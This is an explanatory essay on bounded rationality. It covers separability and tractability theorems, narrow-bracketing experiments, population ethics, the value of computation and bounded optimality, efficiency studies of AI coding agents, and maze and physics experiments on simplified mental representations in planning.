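What should an agent do if its real objective is not separable? It could act as though it had a simpler utility function, one it can maximise exactly. Camara's Theorem 4 shows that this can go very badly. For many objectives, including √(x₁ + x₂ + …), no method that is both rational and tractable can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable result as the number of decisions grows. (The theorem assumes a conjecture slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.)

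The proof uses a menu constructed so that making each decision separately gives a poor result. Suppose there are 100 decisions and 102 equally likely events. In each decision, the agent takes either a common ticket or a private one. Every common ticket pays 1 on events 101 and 102. The private ticket for decision i pays 1 on event i.

An agent that considers each decision separately always takes the common ticket, because it is twice as likely to pay out as the private one. All of its tickets then pay out together or not at all, so its expected result is (2/102) × √100, or about 0.20. Taking all the private tickets would give an expected result of 100/102, or about 0.98. With 10,000 decisions, the common tickets would be worth only 2% as much as the private ones. A Hadwiger separable utility function allows some decisions to interact, but the proof uses a large set of decisions that don't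 interact with each other to construct the same example.

A greedy method does much better. The agent goes through the decisions in order, each time taking the ticket that adds the most to its expected result so far and ignoring later decisions. The first common ticket adds 2/102 and a private one adds 1/102, so the agent starts with a common ticket. Because of the square root, a second common ticket would add only 0.83/102, so the agent takes private tickets after that. It gets 101/102, the best possible result on this menu. Camara proves that the greedy method achieves at least half of the best possible result if the objective never falls as amounts increase and has diminishing returns.

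The greedy method's choices are not rational in Camara's sense, because no continuous utility function has an expected value that they maximise on every menu. With objectives like these, an agent's choices can have any two of three properties (rationality, tractability and a guaranteed share of the best result) but not all three, which Camara calls a choice trilemma. The agent can also run both the greedy and the rational method and take whichever combination scores higher on its real objective. On product menus, it will then never do worse than with the rational method alone.

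One objection to all of these theorems is that they concern the worst case, while an agent may rarely meet a menu as difficult as the one with the tickets. In *Tractable Choice*, Camara imagines an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the other 1%. A sensible person would let it run for a minute and settle for a suboptimal option if it hadn't finished. Camara agrees that this may be reasonable, but replies that the person's choices, though always tractable, aren't rational by the standard definition, which requires the best option every time. So he thinks the objection is to the definition of rationality.

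This defends the theorems but also limits what they imply for a bounded agent. They rule out a fast method that is perfect on every product menu, but not one that is almost always right or whose regret is usually small. But a guarantee of half the best result still allows large regret.

### What people lose by choosing separately

People often bracket their choices even when there are very few combinations to consider. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, gave 150 students two hypothetical decisions, and asked them to look at both before answering:

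| Decision | Safe option | Risky option |
|---|---|---|
| First | A: gain $240 | B: 25% chance to gain $1,000, otherwise nothing |
| Second | C: lose $750 | D: 75% chance to lose $1,000, otherwise nothing |

Most of them (73%) chose A and D, playing safe with the gains and gambling with the losses. Only 3% chose B and C. A and D together give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. B and C together give the same chances, but each outcome is $10 better, a gain of $250 or a loss of $750. When the researchers showed these two combined gambles to another 86 people, all of them chose B and C.

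In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated the experiment in London with real money, in pounds, at one hundredth of the original amounts. Of 53 participants, 28% chose A and D, compared with 60% in Tversky and Kahneman's version with small real stakes. Another 45 participants saw the four combinations written out, and none chose A and D. In a survey of American households with large hypothetical amounts, 66% chose A and D when the decisions were separate, and 6% did when they were combined.

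Not every mistake in the survey came from bracketing. In another problem, 29% of the people who saw the combinations written out chose an even chance of losing $1,000 or losing nothing over an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $100. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation for this. They estimate that people bracketed about 89% of their decisions narrowly. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, so it is less reliable than the direct comparisons between separate and combined choices.

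They also prove that this can happen to almost anyone who brackets narrowly. It is enough that the person would pay more to avoid a given risk at some levels of gain or loss than at others. Ben is like this. Suppose he gets two offers and considers each as if it were all the money he had:

- 4 for certain, or a coin flip for 0 or 10
- 104.90 for certain, or a separate coin flip for 100 or 110

He takes the certain 4 in the first offer, since its utility is 2.00 and the coin flip's expected utility is 1.58. In the second offer he takes the coin flip, since its expected utility is 10.244 and the certain amount's is 10.242. This gives him an even chance of 104 or 114. The opposite choices would have given him an even chance of 104.90 or 114.90, so bracketing has cost him 0.90 with no benefit in return. Only people whose attitude to risk is the same at every level of wealth are safe from this.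 For an expected-utility maximiser, that means having a linear or exponential utility function.

Ben's choices here are rational in Camara's sense, because they maximise the expected value of √x₁ + √x₂. This function is additively separable, but it treats money from the first offer as a different good from money from the second. So an agent can be consistent with some utility function and still throw away money. Camara's theorems give a reason to bracket when there are hundreds of decisions. But computational hardness doesn't explain the experiments, where people seem to bracket even though two decisions with two options each have only four combinations.

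### When people long dead affect the answer

Moral theories also differ in whether we can evaluate them in parts. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, so people whom a choice doesn't affect cancel out when we compare the options. They don't cancel out under average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average welfare. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 5, and their choice would affect nobody else. The child would raise the average if everyone else's average is 4.9, and lower it if that average is 5.1. Everyone else includes the ancient Egyptians, so the couple might need to know how happy the Egyptians were. Philosophers call this the Egyptology objection. Derek Parfit, who made it famous in 1984, thought it absurd that research in Egyptology could be relevant to whether we should have children.

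Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that the difference between the two kinds of theory shrinks when the unaffected population is large. Let Z be this background population, with average welfare c, and let X be the people who exist only if we choose one option or whose welfare depends on the choice. If |X| and |Z| are the numbers of people in each group, then

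average welfare of X and Z together = c + (total welfare of X − c|X|) / (|X| + |Z|).

To compare X with an alternative population Y, we compare two fractions of this form. If Z is much larger than both X and Y, the denominators are almost the same, so the option with the larger numerator ranks higher. The numerator is a sum in which each person contributes their welfare minus c. Ranking outcomes by this sum is called critical-level utilitarianism, which is additively separable.

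For example, suppose that ten billion people have a welfare of 1. We can raise them all to 2, or leave them as they are and create 100 billion new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, average utilitarianism favours raising the existing people, because that makes the average 2, while creating new people would leave it below 1.5. Now suppose there is also a background population whose average welfare is 1. By the critical-level sum, raising the existing people is worth 10 billion and creating the new ones is worth 50 billion. Average utilitarianism also favours creating the new people once the background exceeds 15 billion people.

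Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other theories. Some theories that penalise inequality come to agree with prioritarianism, an additively separable theory that gives extra weight to benefits for people who are badly off. Tarsney and Thomas also argue that the real background population is large enough for these results to matter in practice, since it includes past people and animals and perhaps distant aliens. They think it is at least orders of magnitude larger than the present and near-future human population.

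This agreement has limits. How large the background must be depends on the options, and for some theories between total and average utilitarianism there is no general threshold. Geometric rank-discounted utilitarianism, which gives each person less weight than the next worse-off person, never comes to agree with any additively separable theory that counts every increase in welfare as an improvement. Much of the argument also does not apply to a version of average utilitarianism that counts only future people, because it excludes past lives from the background.

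The result doesn't answer the Egyptology objection either. The couple still have to compare their child's welfare with c, which depends on how happy the Egyptians were. But they can use the single number c instead of considering each past life separately, and the same value works for every other choice that doesn't affect the background population.

A large background has a similar effect on Ben. Suppose he has savings of 10,000 and many bets to decide on today, which together will pay him between 0 and 100. Over that range, √(10,000 + x) stays within 0.00125 of the straight line 100 + x/200. If he uses the line, he can decide on each bet by its expected payout without looking at the others, even if the payouts are correlated. By the regret bound, he loses at most 0.00125 units of utility this way, about as much as an extra 0.25 in money would give him.

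## Deciding what to compute and when to stop

Ben loses at most 0.00125 units of utility by using the straight line, so an exact calculation is worth doing only if the time and effort it takes reduce his utility by less than that. Other calculations are worth far more, and an agent that can't do all of them has to choose which to do and when to stop and act. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, treats this as part of rationality itself, which includes knowing when to skip the more demanding kinds of thinking.

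### What a calculation is worth

In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed judging a piece of computing as we judge any other action, by its expected effect on utility. The value of computation is the expected improvement in the decision from one more piece of computing, minus its cost. In essence, as Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, summarises it,

V(S) = E[U(α_S) − U(α)] − TC(|S|),

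where α is the action the agent would take now, α_S is the action it would take after doing the computation S, and TC(|S|) is the cost of the time that S takes. The agent keeps doing the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, and then acts.

Suppose Ana has a notebook of barometer readings and a table for turning them into a forecast, but hasn't yet calculated the forecast. Assume for simplicity that the calculation would settle whether it will rain. The train is better by 0.80 units of utility if it rains, and the car is better by 0.45 if it is dry. The probability of a dry day is 0.6, so without the forecast she takes the train. If she calculates that it will rain, she still takes the train and gains nothing. If she calculates that it will be dry, she switches to the car and gains 0.45. The calculation is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 units, and she should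 do it only if the time and effort it takes would reduce her utility by less than that.

The whole gain comes from the chance that the working changes her choice. A rough version that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whatever the weather, is worth only 0.152. With it, she gains an average of 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.216 from taking the car on dry days and loses 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.064 from taking it on wet ones. A version that is right 54% of the time is slightly better than guessing, but it is worth nothing because she should take the train whatever the result.

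Giving the forecast a probability is odd, because the readings and the table already determine it, and standard probability theory assumes that an agent knows everything its evidence implies. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gets around this by treating the result of each computation as another random variable. Ana then gives "the working shows rain" a probability of 0.4, just as she would if she were about to look out of the window. This makes the formula usable, but an ideal Bayesian agent wouldn't have such probabilities.

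The formula also assumes that the cost depends only on how long the computation takes. Liu lists this as a simplification, and it can be false. If the train leaves in five minutes and the computation takes ten, Ana will miss the train if she finishes it.

### Choosing between calculations

Hay and colleagues study an agent that can run simulations to estimate how good each option is, and then picks the option with the highest expected utility. The agent tries to maximise the expected utility of its pick minus cN, where N is the number of simulations it runs and c is the penalty for each one.

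Which calculation is most useful can depend on the value of an option that the calculation isn't about. In one of their examples, which we can imagine as a choice of restaurant, the first restaurant is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and the second is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. You know what the third is worth, and you can find out what either of the others is worth at a cost of 0.2. If the third is worth 0, it's best to investigate the first, because you would choose the second over the third even if the second were worth only 0.25. But if the third is worth 1, it's best to investigate the second, because you could go to the third if the second turned out to be worth only 0.25.

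On average, though not necessarily in every case, the best policy loses no more utility to computation than perfect information about the decision would be worth. Hay and colleagues prove that its expected number of simulations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c, the utility lost per simulation. If the barometer calculation came in steps that each reduced utility by 0.01, the best policy would take at most 27 steps on average.

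An agent following the best policy can still lose more utility by simulating than perfect information is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Each simulation of the uncertain option lowers utility by 0.005, and perfect information is worth about 0.083, slightly more than the loss from 16 simulations. The best policy is to keep simulating until successes and failures differ by two. If they are level after 16 simulations, the agent knows exactly as much about the options as it did at the start, so simulating is still worthwhile, regardless of the utility already lost. The agent therefore continues, and in about one decision in 650 its total loss exceeds the value of perfect information.

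### What a few samples buy

Suppose you have to bet on one of two teams. You don't know the first team's chance of winning, and you think every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. You can run simulations in which the first team has the same chance of winning as in the real match, and then bet on the team that wins more of them.

| Simulations | Chance that the bet is right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
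| 1 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.700 |
| 9 | 0.727 |
| 99 | 0.748 |
| unlimited | 0.750 |

You will be right 2/3 of the time after one simulation and, because the match itself involves luck, only 3/4 of the time after unlimited simulations. One simulation therefore provides two thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. If a correct bet is worth 1 unit and you have to fix the number of simulations in advance, running exactly one is best whenever each simulation reduces your payoff by between about 0.017 and 0.167 units. Edward Vul and colleagues used calculations like this in *One and Done?* (2014) to argue that people may often do best by deciding after very few samples.

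When there are many options, small samples also tend to make the one with the highest estimate look better than it is. Suppose ten hotels are equally good and you estimate the quality of each with a standard error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.54 units too high on average, because you picked that hotel partly for its error. With a hundred hotels, the figure is about 2.5. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

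If the hotels really are equally good, you lose nothing whichever one you choose. But suppose there is also an eleventh hotel that you know well, and it is 1 unit better than the others. If you take the estimates at face value, you will pass it over 82% of the time, with a regret of 1 each time. You could halve the error by taking four times as many samples for every hotel, but discounting the estimates takes less work. If you expect hotels to vary in quality by about as much as your estimates vary by error, the right discount moves each estimate halfway back towards the average. An agent that stops thinking as soon as one option seems far enough ahead needs this correction too, or it will often stop because of an error.

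### Thinking about how much to think

To calculate that the working was worth 0.27, Ana had to consider each possible forecast, how likely it was and what she would do in response. If the working was short, she might as well have done it instead of estimating its value. She could first ask whether the working's value was worth estimating, but answering that would take thought too, and the same question would apply to each further round of thought.

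Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that the metalevel problem, deciding which computations to do, is often harder than the original one. For example, an agent might have to choose between an option that succeeds half the time and one with an unknown chance of success, where each simulation reduces its utility by 0.001. Hay and colleagues' results imply that the best policy never runs more than 247 simulations. But to find that policy by working backwards, the agent might have to evaluate about 31,000 possible tallies of successes and failures, which could take longer than running the simulations.

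Russell and Wefald's solution was to evaluate each computation as if it were the last one before acting. This one-step estimate takes much less computation because the agent doesn't have to plan a sequence of computations. Hay and colleagues prove that it never makes the agent continue when the best policy would stop. But it often makes the agent stop too early. In the betting example, a second simulation alone can't improve the choice, because it can only confirm the first or produce a tie. An agent that looks one step ahead therefore stops after one simulation, even if simulations use almost no resources.

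Russell and Wefald call this assumption "untenable in general" in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, but it worked well in practice. Their Othello program used it to choose which moves to explore, and soundly beat a program that used alpha-beta search, a standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions the same way, so the improvement came from better choices about what to compute.

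An agent can also learn to estimate what a computation is worth. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) note that the benefit of a computation, including any that follow it, is at least the benefit of doing one computation and then acting, and at most the benefit of perfect information. Both bounds are easier to estimate than the benefit itself. Their method takes a weighted average of the two bounds and the benefit of perfect information about only the variables that the computation concerns, then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. It finds good weights by trying them out on thousands of practice decisions.

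They tested this on choices between two and five options, each with an unknown chance of success, where the agent could run up to 24 simulations. The scores are the average reward minus the cost of computing:

| Way of choosing computations | Average score |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 |
| Learned estimate | 0.654 |
| One-step estimate | 0.60 |
| Always simulate as much as possible | 0.20 |

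The learned estimate also did better than the one-step estimate on planning problems, scoring 0.392 per action compared with 0.307. Callaway and colleagues could compare it with the best possible policy only on the smallest of these problems, because finding that policy for the larger ones would have taken far more than six hours.

Callaway and colleagues also tested whether choosing computations takes too much time to be worthwhile. In their test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to run simulations of a tornado before deciding which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate. The penalty is 1 for an unnecessary evacuation and 20 for failing to evacuate a badly hit city, so she should evacuate any city whose risk is above 5%. Every city starts at 10%. One simulation in which a city escapes lowers its risk to exactly 5%, where staying is still no better than evacuating, so a one-step estimate gives the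 first simulation no value. A second such result lowers the risk to about 3.3%, and she can leave the city alone. The learned method took a few milliseconds to choose each simulation, while the simulations took from 15 minutes to 16 hours. Even when the researchers allowed 3.6 seconds per choice, the manager lost at most one simulation and made better decisions than by dividing the simulations evenly among the cities.

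The comparison leaves out training time, and training is worthwhile only if the agent faces many similar decisions. The method also assumes the agent has an exact model of how its own computations will change its beliefs. The time needed to calculate the value of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities, though sampling can approximate that value.

Ana could avoid most of this by adopting a fixed policy, such as always working out the forecast before she visits her sister. If working it out reduces her utility by 0.10 and every visit is like this one, she gains 0.17 each time, or about 8.8 units over a year of weekly visits. She could use up several units choosing the policy and still gain overall. (Storing the results of earlier decisions is another way to avoid repeated thought.) But she will also follow the policy on clear mornings when the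 chance of rain is 0.05. On those mornings she would drive if she had no forecast, and working one out is worth only 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04, so she loses 0.06 by following the policy.

### Bounded optimality

Russell and Subramanian base a theory of rationality on choosing such policies. They contrast it with what the mathematician I. J. Good called type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility after subtracting the utility lost by deliberating. Applied to each decision separately, Good's standard requires the agent to find the best sequence of computations for that decision. In a chess game with a time limit, the agent would have to work out which positions to examine, and in what order, to find the best move before time runs out. Working that out may take far longer than the time limit allows.

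Their alternative evaluates the agent's whole program. Let M be a machine and E a set of environments with a probability for each. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = the program l that can run on M with the highest value of V(l, M, E),

where V is the average utility of what happens when the machine runs the program in those environments. Time spent on choosing computations counts against the program in the same way as any other delay. No further level of reasoning is needed to judge whether the program thinks too much, because it would then score lower than a program that thinks less.

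Some program always meets this standard. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one has the best expected results at tournament chess. But Russell and Subramanian argue that no program could always choose the best move in the time allowed. Programs that would eventually find it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

For simple machines we can find the best program. Suppose a machine can run any of several procedures, each with an expected quality q and a running time t. If each unit of time costs c, Russell and Subramanian prove that the best program runs just the procedure with the highest q − ct. Ana has three procedures to choose from:

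| Procedure | Minutes | Expected gain over driving without a forecast | Best if a minute costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the train without a forecast | 0 | 0.050 | more than 0.152 |
| Do the rough working | 1 | 0.202 | 0.0295 to 0.152 |
| Do the full working | 5 | 0.320 | less than 0.0295 |

If the deadline is known and finishing early has no benefit, the best program runs the highest-quality procedure that will finish in time. If the deadline is uncertain, the choice also depends on each procedure's chance of finishing in time. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a machine that has to sort each letter before the next one arrives. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A procedure with a quality of 0.7 that takes seven seconds has a 30% chance of finishing in time, so its expected value is 0.21. One with a quality of 0.5 that takes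 five seconds has a 50% chance, so its expected value is 0.25, and the machine should use the faster one.

Bounded optimality moves the work of finding the best program from the agent to a designer, or to whatever process of learning or evolution produced the agent. That work still has to be done. Russell and Subramanian, for example, say they don't yet know the best chess program for a personal computer.

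The standard also depends heavily on E. If the only environment is Schwarz's bet on the factors of 82,717, the best program prints "181 and 457". It gets the right answer, but only because the designer put it there. To count as good at factoring, a program has to do well on a wide range of numbers, and someone has to decide which numbers to include. Ana's barometer policy is likewise good or bad only relative to the mix of weather on the days when she travels.

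### Making the cost part of utility

For Russell and Subramanian, utility depends only on what happens in the environment, and thinking matters because it causes delay. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, instead let each player's utility in a game depend directly on the computing that player does. Computing can then lower utility even when nobody is in a hurry. If Ana dislikes arithmetic, doing it lowers her utility even on the evening before her journey.

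This changes some basic results in game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Every finite game has one if players can randomise freely, but Halpern and Pass show that a game may have none when computation lowers a player's utility. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random takes slightly more effort than always playing the same move. A player who randomises in equilibrium must expect equally good results from each move she might play, so she could save the effort by always playing one of them. But if she always plays rock, her opponent will always play paper, and she will want to switch to scissors. The same problem arises with any fixed move, so there is no equilibrium.

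Their approach may also explain how people actually play some games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If they play a known number of rounds, the standard theory predicts that they will defect from the start. The reasoning begins with the last round, when there is no future cooperation to protect. But a player has to keep count to know which round is the last. If defecting in the last round raises her utility by 2 units and keeping count lowers it by 3, she does better to keep cooperating for as long as her opponent does.

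Limits on computation can explain cooperation even when utility includes no penalty for computing. Russell and Subramanian cite a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman, which shows that if players have a number of internal states less than exponential in the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate. Neyman's players are unable to do the required computing, unlike the player who could count but chooses not to in order to save 3 units.

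Subtracting the effort of thinking from utility makes it easy to excuse mistakes. The people in Rabin and Weizsäcker's London experiment who chose the dominated pair of gambles gave up only ten pence. If avoiding the work of adding up the combinations was worth more than ten pence to them, their choice was rational by this standard. We can excuse almost any failure to think this way unless we have an independent measure of how much people want to avoid the effort.

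### Whether AI agents match their effort to the task

AI agents built on language models decide how much to compute whenever they choose whether to read another file, call another tool or continue reasoning. Yin and Feng (2026) argue in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* that these agents often do too much. They describe an agent that spent several minutes re-reading a website's files to replace one icon. They propose that an agent first estimate how much of a project a task involves, then make the smallest edit likely to work, and look further only if a check fails.

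Yin and Feng's largest reductions in resource use come from a simulator with 121 editing tasks and no language model. Hand-written policies stand in for the agent, and each can make an edit once it has found the right place. Resource use combines time, tool calls, files read and tokens, which are the small pieces of text that language models process. Estimating first used 85% less than reading every file, and both policies completed every task. But Yin and Feng chose reading every file as an upper bound. Compared with a policy that retrieved relevant files and followed links between them, estimating first used only 16% less, and on the hardest third of the tasks it used more. Without the final check, which gives the method the option to look further, it failed on 18 tasks whose wording obscured part of the work.

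They then gave GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, five edits to a real software library with ten files. It did each edit three times under each of three sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Files read per task | Tokens per task | Seconds per task | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 2.0 | 98,611 | 192 | 80% |
| Alternate between reasoning and acting | 2.0 | 83,878 | 166 | 100% |
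| Estimate first | 1.7 | 80,503 | 158 | 93% |

GPT-4o read between one and four files on average, even when instructed to read everything. Estimating first used 4% fewer tokens overall than the ordinary instructions, but it used about a third fewer on one edit and about a third more on another. The only estimate-first run that failed did so because it reached the provider's usage limit. Fifteen runs for each set of instructions are too few to show that estimating first is better.

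It also doesn't reproduce the simulator result that waste is proportionally greatest on the easiest tasks. Under the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o used about 21 times the minimum number of tokens on the two easiest edits, 12 times on the middle two and 26 times on the hardest. These ratios overstate the waste, because the minimum covers only the files the edit required, while the totals include all the text sent to the model. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer agents may behave differently. Yin and Feng cite another 2026 system, Ares, which sets a model's reasoning effort separately for each step. Its developers report up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with a similar success rate.

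Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want AI systems to apply the value of computation explicitly. A controller would keep probabilities for a few latent variables, such as whether a piece of code will pass its tests, and call another tool only if the expected improvement justified the resources used. They grant that ordinary prompting works well on short, low-stakes tasks, and that there is little evidence that it fails for lack of explicit probabilities. But they argue that prompting will become inadequate as tasks get longer and mistakes more serious.

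They also warn that repeated tool calls can give correlated evidence. Suppose the odds are 9 to 1 that some code works, releasing broken code reduces utility by 20, and running a test that would certainly reveal a fault reduces it by 1. A quick review is twice as likely to approve working code as broken code, so an approval raises the odds to 18 to 1. The test is worth 20/19, or about 1.05, so the controller should run it. If a second review repeats the first, the odds should stay at 18 to 1. But if the controller treats the reviews as independent, it will raise the odds to 36 to 1, value the test at about 0.54 and release the code without running it.

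## Experiments on which parts of a scene people represent when they plan

A controller that decides whether to run one more test saves effort while keeping the same model. People can also save effort by planning with a smaller model. Someone crossing a cluttered living room to open a window may plan around the coffee table without thinking about the bookcase. A construal is a simplified version of a situation that keeps only some of its objects or variables. Psychologists have studied which construals people use, mostly by having them plan routes through mazes.

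### Weighing a plan against its complexity

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose that people balance the quality of their plan against the number of things they have to consider. They call this value-guided construal. The value of representing a situation by the construal c is

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|,

where π_c is the plan that would be best if the situation contained only the things in c, U(π_c) is the utility of following that plan in the real situation, and |c| is the number of things in c. If you think about pulling the coffee table but not about the couch behind you, your plan looks fine until you back into the couch.

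In their mazes, each step lowers utility by 1 until the traveller reaches the goal, and each obstacle in the construal lowers the value by 1. Suppose a maze has seven obstacles, one of which blocks the short way to the goal. The long way is clear and takes 12 steps.

| Obstacles in the construal | Resulting plan | Utility of following it | Value of the construal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short way, pushing against the obstacle forever | −100 | −100 |
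| The one that blocks the short way | Long way | −11.4 | −12.4 |
| All seven | Long way | −11.4 | −18.4 |

Each step counts 1% less than the one before, so 12 steps add up to 11.4 and an endless walk adds up to 100. The best construal contains only the obstacle on the short route, although the traveller takes the other route and never comes near it. Ana's rain was relevant in a similar way, since she needed to know about it even though it couldn't slow her train.

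To predict which obstacles people would represent in a maze, Ho and colleagues found the best plan for each of the 128 combinations of its seven obstacles and scored that plan in the full maze. They then calculated how likely each obstacle was to be in a person's construal, assuming that people usually pick one with a high value. They don't claim that people do this calculation, which would mean solving over a billion mazes if there were 30 obstacles.

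### What people notice and remember

In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through twelve mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction. The model also predicted awareness when the obstacles vanished after the first step, which forced people to plan their whole route in advance.

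People may not accurately report what they were aware of, so Ho and colleagues also tested their memory directly. They designed four mazes in which some obstacles affected the choice of route but were far from the best route. Afterwards, people saw two possible positions for an obstacle and said which was real. Value-guided construal predicted how often they were right and how confident they were.

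Someone might remember an obstacle just from looking at the maze or moving past it, so Ho and colleagues used two control groups. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while watching for a red dot, and the other followed a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. The model still helped explain the planners' memories after Ho and colleagues accounted for what these two groups remembered.

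They also tried to observe planning as it happened by hiding each obstacle until the person moved the mouse over it. The model predicted which obstacles people uncovered and how long they kept the mouse there, in the original mazes (167 people) and in the four special ones (179 people).

Ho and colleagues compared their model, value-guided construal, with ten other predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal and how often a step-by-step search for a route would run into it. For each of the nine measures, removing value-guided construal worsened the overall fit the most or second most of any predictor. But in the first experiment, removing an obstacle's distance from the person's actual path worsened the fit about twice as much as removing value-guided construal. So people's awareness of an obstacle depended on how useful it was for planning and, to a large extent, on how close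 it was to their path.

### Adding objects only when they get in the way

Finding the best construal takes more work than planning with every object, because the planner has to test each construal in the full situation. This is a version of the regress that arises when an agent tries to judge its own computations. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, avoid it with a model that never compares construals. It starts with only a few things, such as the traveller, the goal and the walls that every maze shares, and then repeats four steps:

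1. Simulate: imagine the next step of the current plan.
2. Look ahead: check the visible scene for anything in the way.
3. Encode: add any such object to the construal, and make a new plan if the object blocks the old one.
4. Forget: drop objects at random, with those that haven't mattered for a while more likely to go.

In the maze where the short route is blocked, the model first plans to take that route. It simulates following the route until it meets the obstacle, then adds the obstacle to its construal and plans a new route from there. It reaches the goal after representing one of the seven obstacles. The construal is whatever remains in memory at the end. As in lazy evaluation, the model computes an object's effect only when the simulation needs it.

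A procedure like this can sometimes find the same plan as an agent that considers everything. Obstacles only close routes, so if the shortest route around the known obstacles turns out to be clear, no route in the full maze can be shorter. An agent would therefore end up with a best route if it always found the shortest route around the obstacles it knew about and started again from the beginning whenever it imagined hitting a new one. Chen and colleagues' model doesn't guarantee this, because its search is partly random and it replans from wherever the imagined traveller has reached. The argument also fails for things that open routes, because an agent that checks only what lies on its current path can miss a gate that would have halved the journey.

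### Comparing the two models

Chen and colleagues reanalysed all nine measures from the maze experiments and then ran experiments of their own, in which people predicted where a ball would land after falling through a set of obstacles. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and what people did in five of these tests:

| Measure | Just-in-time | Value-guided construal |
|---|---|---|
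| Recall of maze obstacles | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Uncovering obstacles, original mazes | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Uncovering obstacles, special mazes | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Recall in the ball task, Experiment 2A | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Recall in the ball task, Experiment 2B | 0.84 | −0.65 |

The models make almost the same predictions about maze recall and do about equally well on it. The just-in-time model clearly better predicts which obstacles people uncover with the mouse. But this test puts value-guided construal at a slight disadvantage, because people have to uncover an obstacle before they can tell whether it matters. Chen and colleagues also fitted the just-in-time model separately to each measure. For the original mazes, the best fit to people's uncovering oddly made the imagined search prioritize squares farther from the goal.

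In Experiment 2A, 220 people clicked where they expected the ball to land. On a third of the trials, they then had to say which of two positions an object had been in. The just-in-time model explained a good deal of the variation in recall that value-guided construal left unexplained (a partial correlation of 0.49), while value-guided construal added very little to the just-in-time model (0.08). The forgetting step didn't contribute to this, because the model fitted best with no forgetting.

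Experiment 2B had 50 participants and used two kinds of object for which the models make opposite predictions. There were five buckets on the ground, and people had to choose the one the ball was most likely to land in.

The ball was certain to hit the first kind of object, but the collision made almost no difference to the result. For example, the ball might bounce off a block and then fall into a funnel that it would have reached anyway. Value-guided construal leaves such a block out, because including it adds complexity without improving the prediction. The just-in-time model includes it, because the imagined ball hits it every time.

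The ball would hit the second kind of object only about half the time, but a hit would send the ball to a different bucket. Suppose the ball lands in bucket 4 if it hits the object and in bucket 2 if it misses. Someone who ignores the object will be sure the ball will land in bucket 2, when both buckets are about equally likely, so value-guided construal gives this object a high value. The just-in-time model includes it in only about half of its simulations.

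People remembered the blocks that made no difference better than the objects that could change the outcome. Chen and colleagues kept the model settings they had fitted to Experiment 2A, so they hadn't adjusted them to produce this result.

People therefore represent some things that aren't relevant variables for their decision. This needn't be a mistake, because they may have to imagine the bounce to find out that it makes no difference. Unlike Ana, they have no causal graph that shows in advance what they can leave out.

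The result is strong evidence against value-guided construal as an account of what people remember in this task. It is weaker evidence for the particular steps of the just-in-time model, because any theory in which people remember what they imagine the ball hitting would predict the same pattern. An earlier write-up of this research, *"Just In Time" representations for mental simulation in intuitive physics*, reports that the expected frequency of contact with the ball best predicted memory.

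Two further experiments, with 100 people each, tested whether people remember whatever they look at. In one, some objects were solid and others were like paint on the wall, so the ball passed through them. People remembered solid objects better, especially those the ball would hit early. The other experiment used pairs of nearly identical scenes with a teleporter, which moves the ball from its entrance to its exit. Swapping the entrance and exit changed which objects the ball would hit. People's recall score was 0.69 for objects the ball would hit and no better than chance for the rest. Since the two scenes looked almost the same, the difference must come largely from the path people imagined.

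### How much work each method saves

Chen and colleagues also compared the efficiency of different planning methods on 40 randomly generated mazes, each with five to ten obstacles. They scored a method by

V = −(length of the plan) − α × (positions searched) − β × (obstacles represented),

where α and β set how much computing and remembering count against it. The four methods were just-in-time planning, value-guided construal, planning with every obstacle, and planning with a random selection of obstacles.

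Just-in-time planning had the highest score for most values of α and β. Value-guided construal scored highest only when there was no penalty for computing and a small penalty for remembering an obstacle. Planning with every obstacle scored highest when the penalty for computing was large and the penalty for remembering was small, presumably because a planner that represents all the obstacles doesn't have to keep making new plans.

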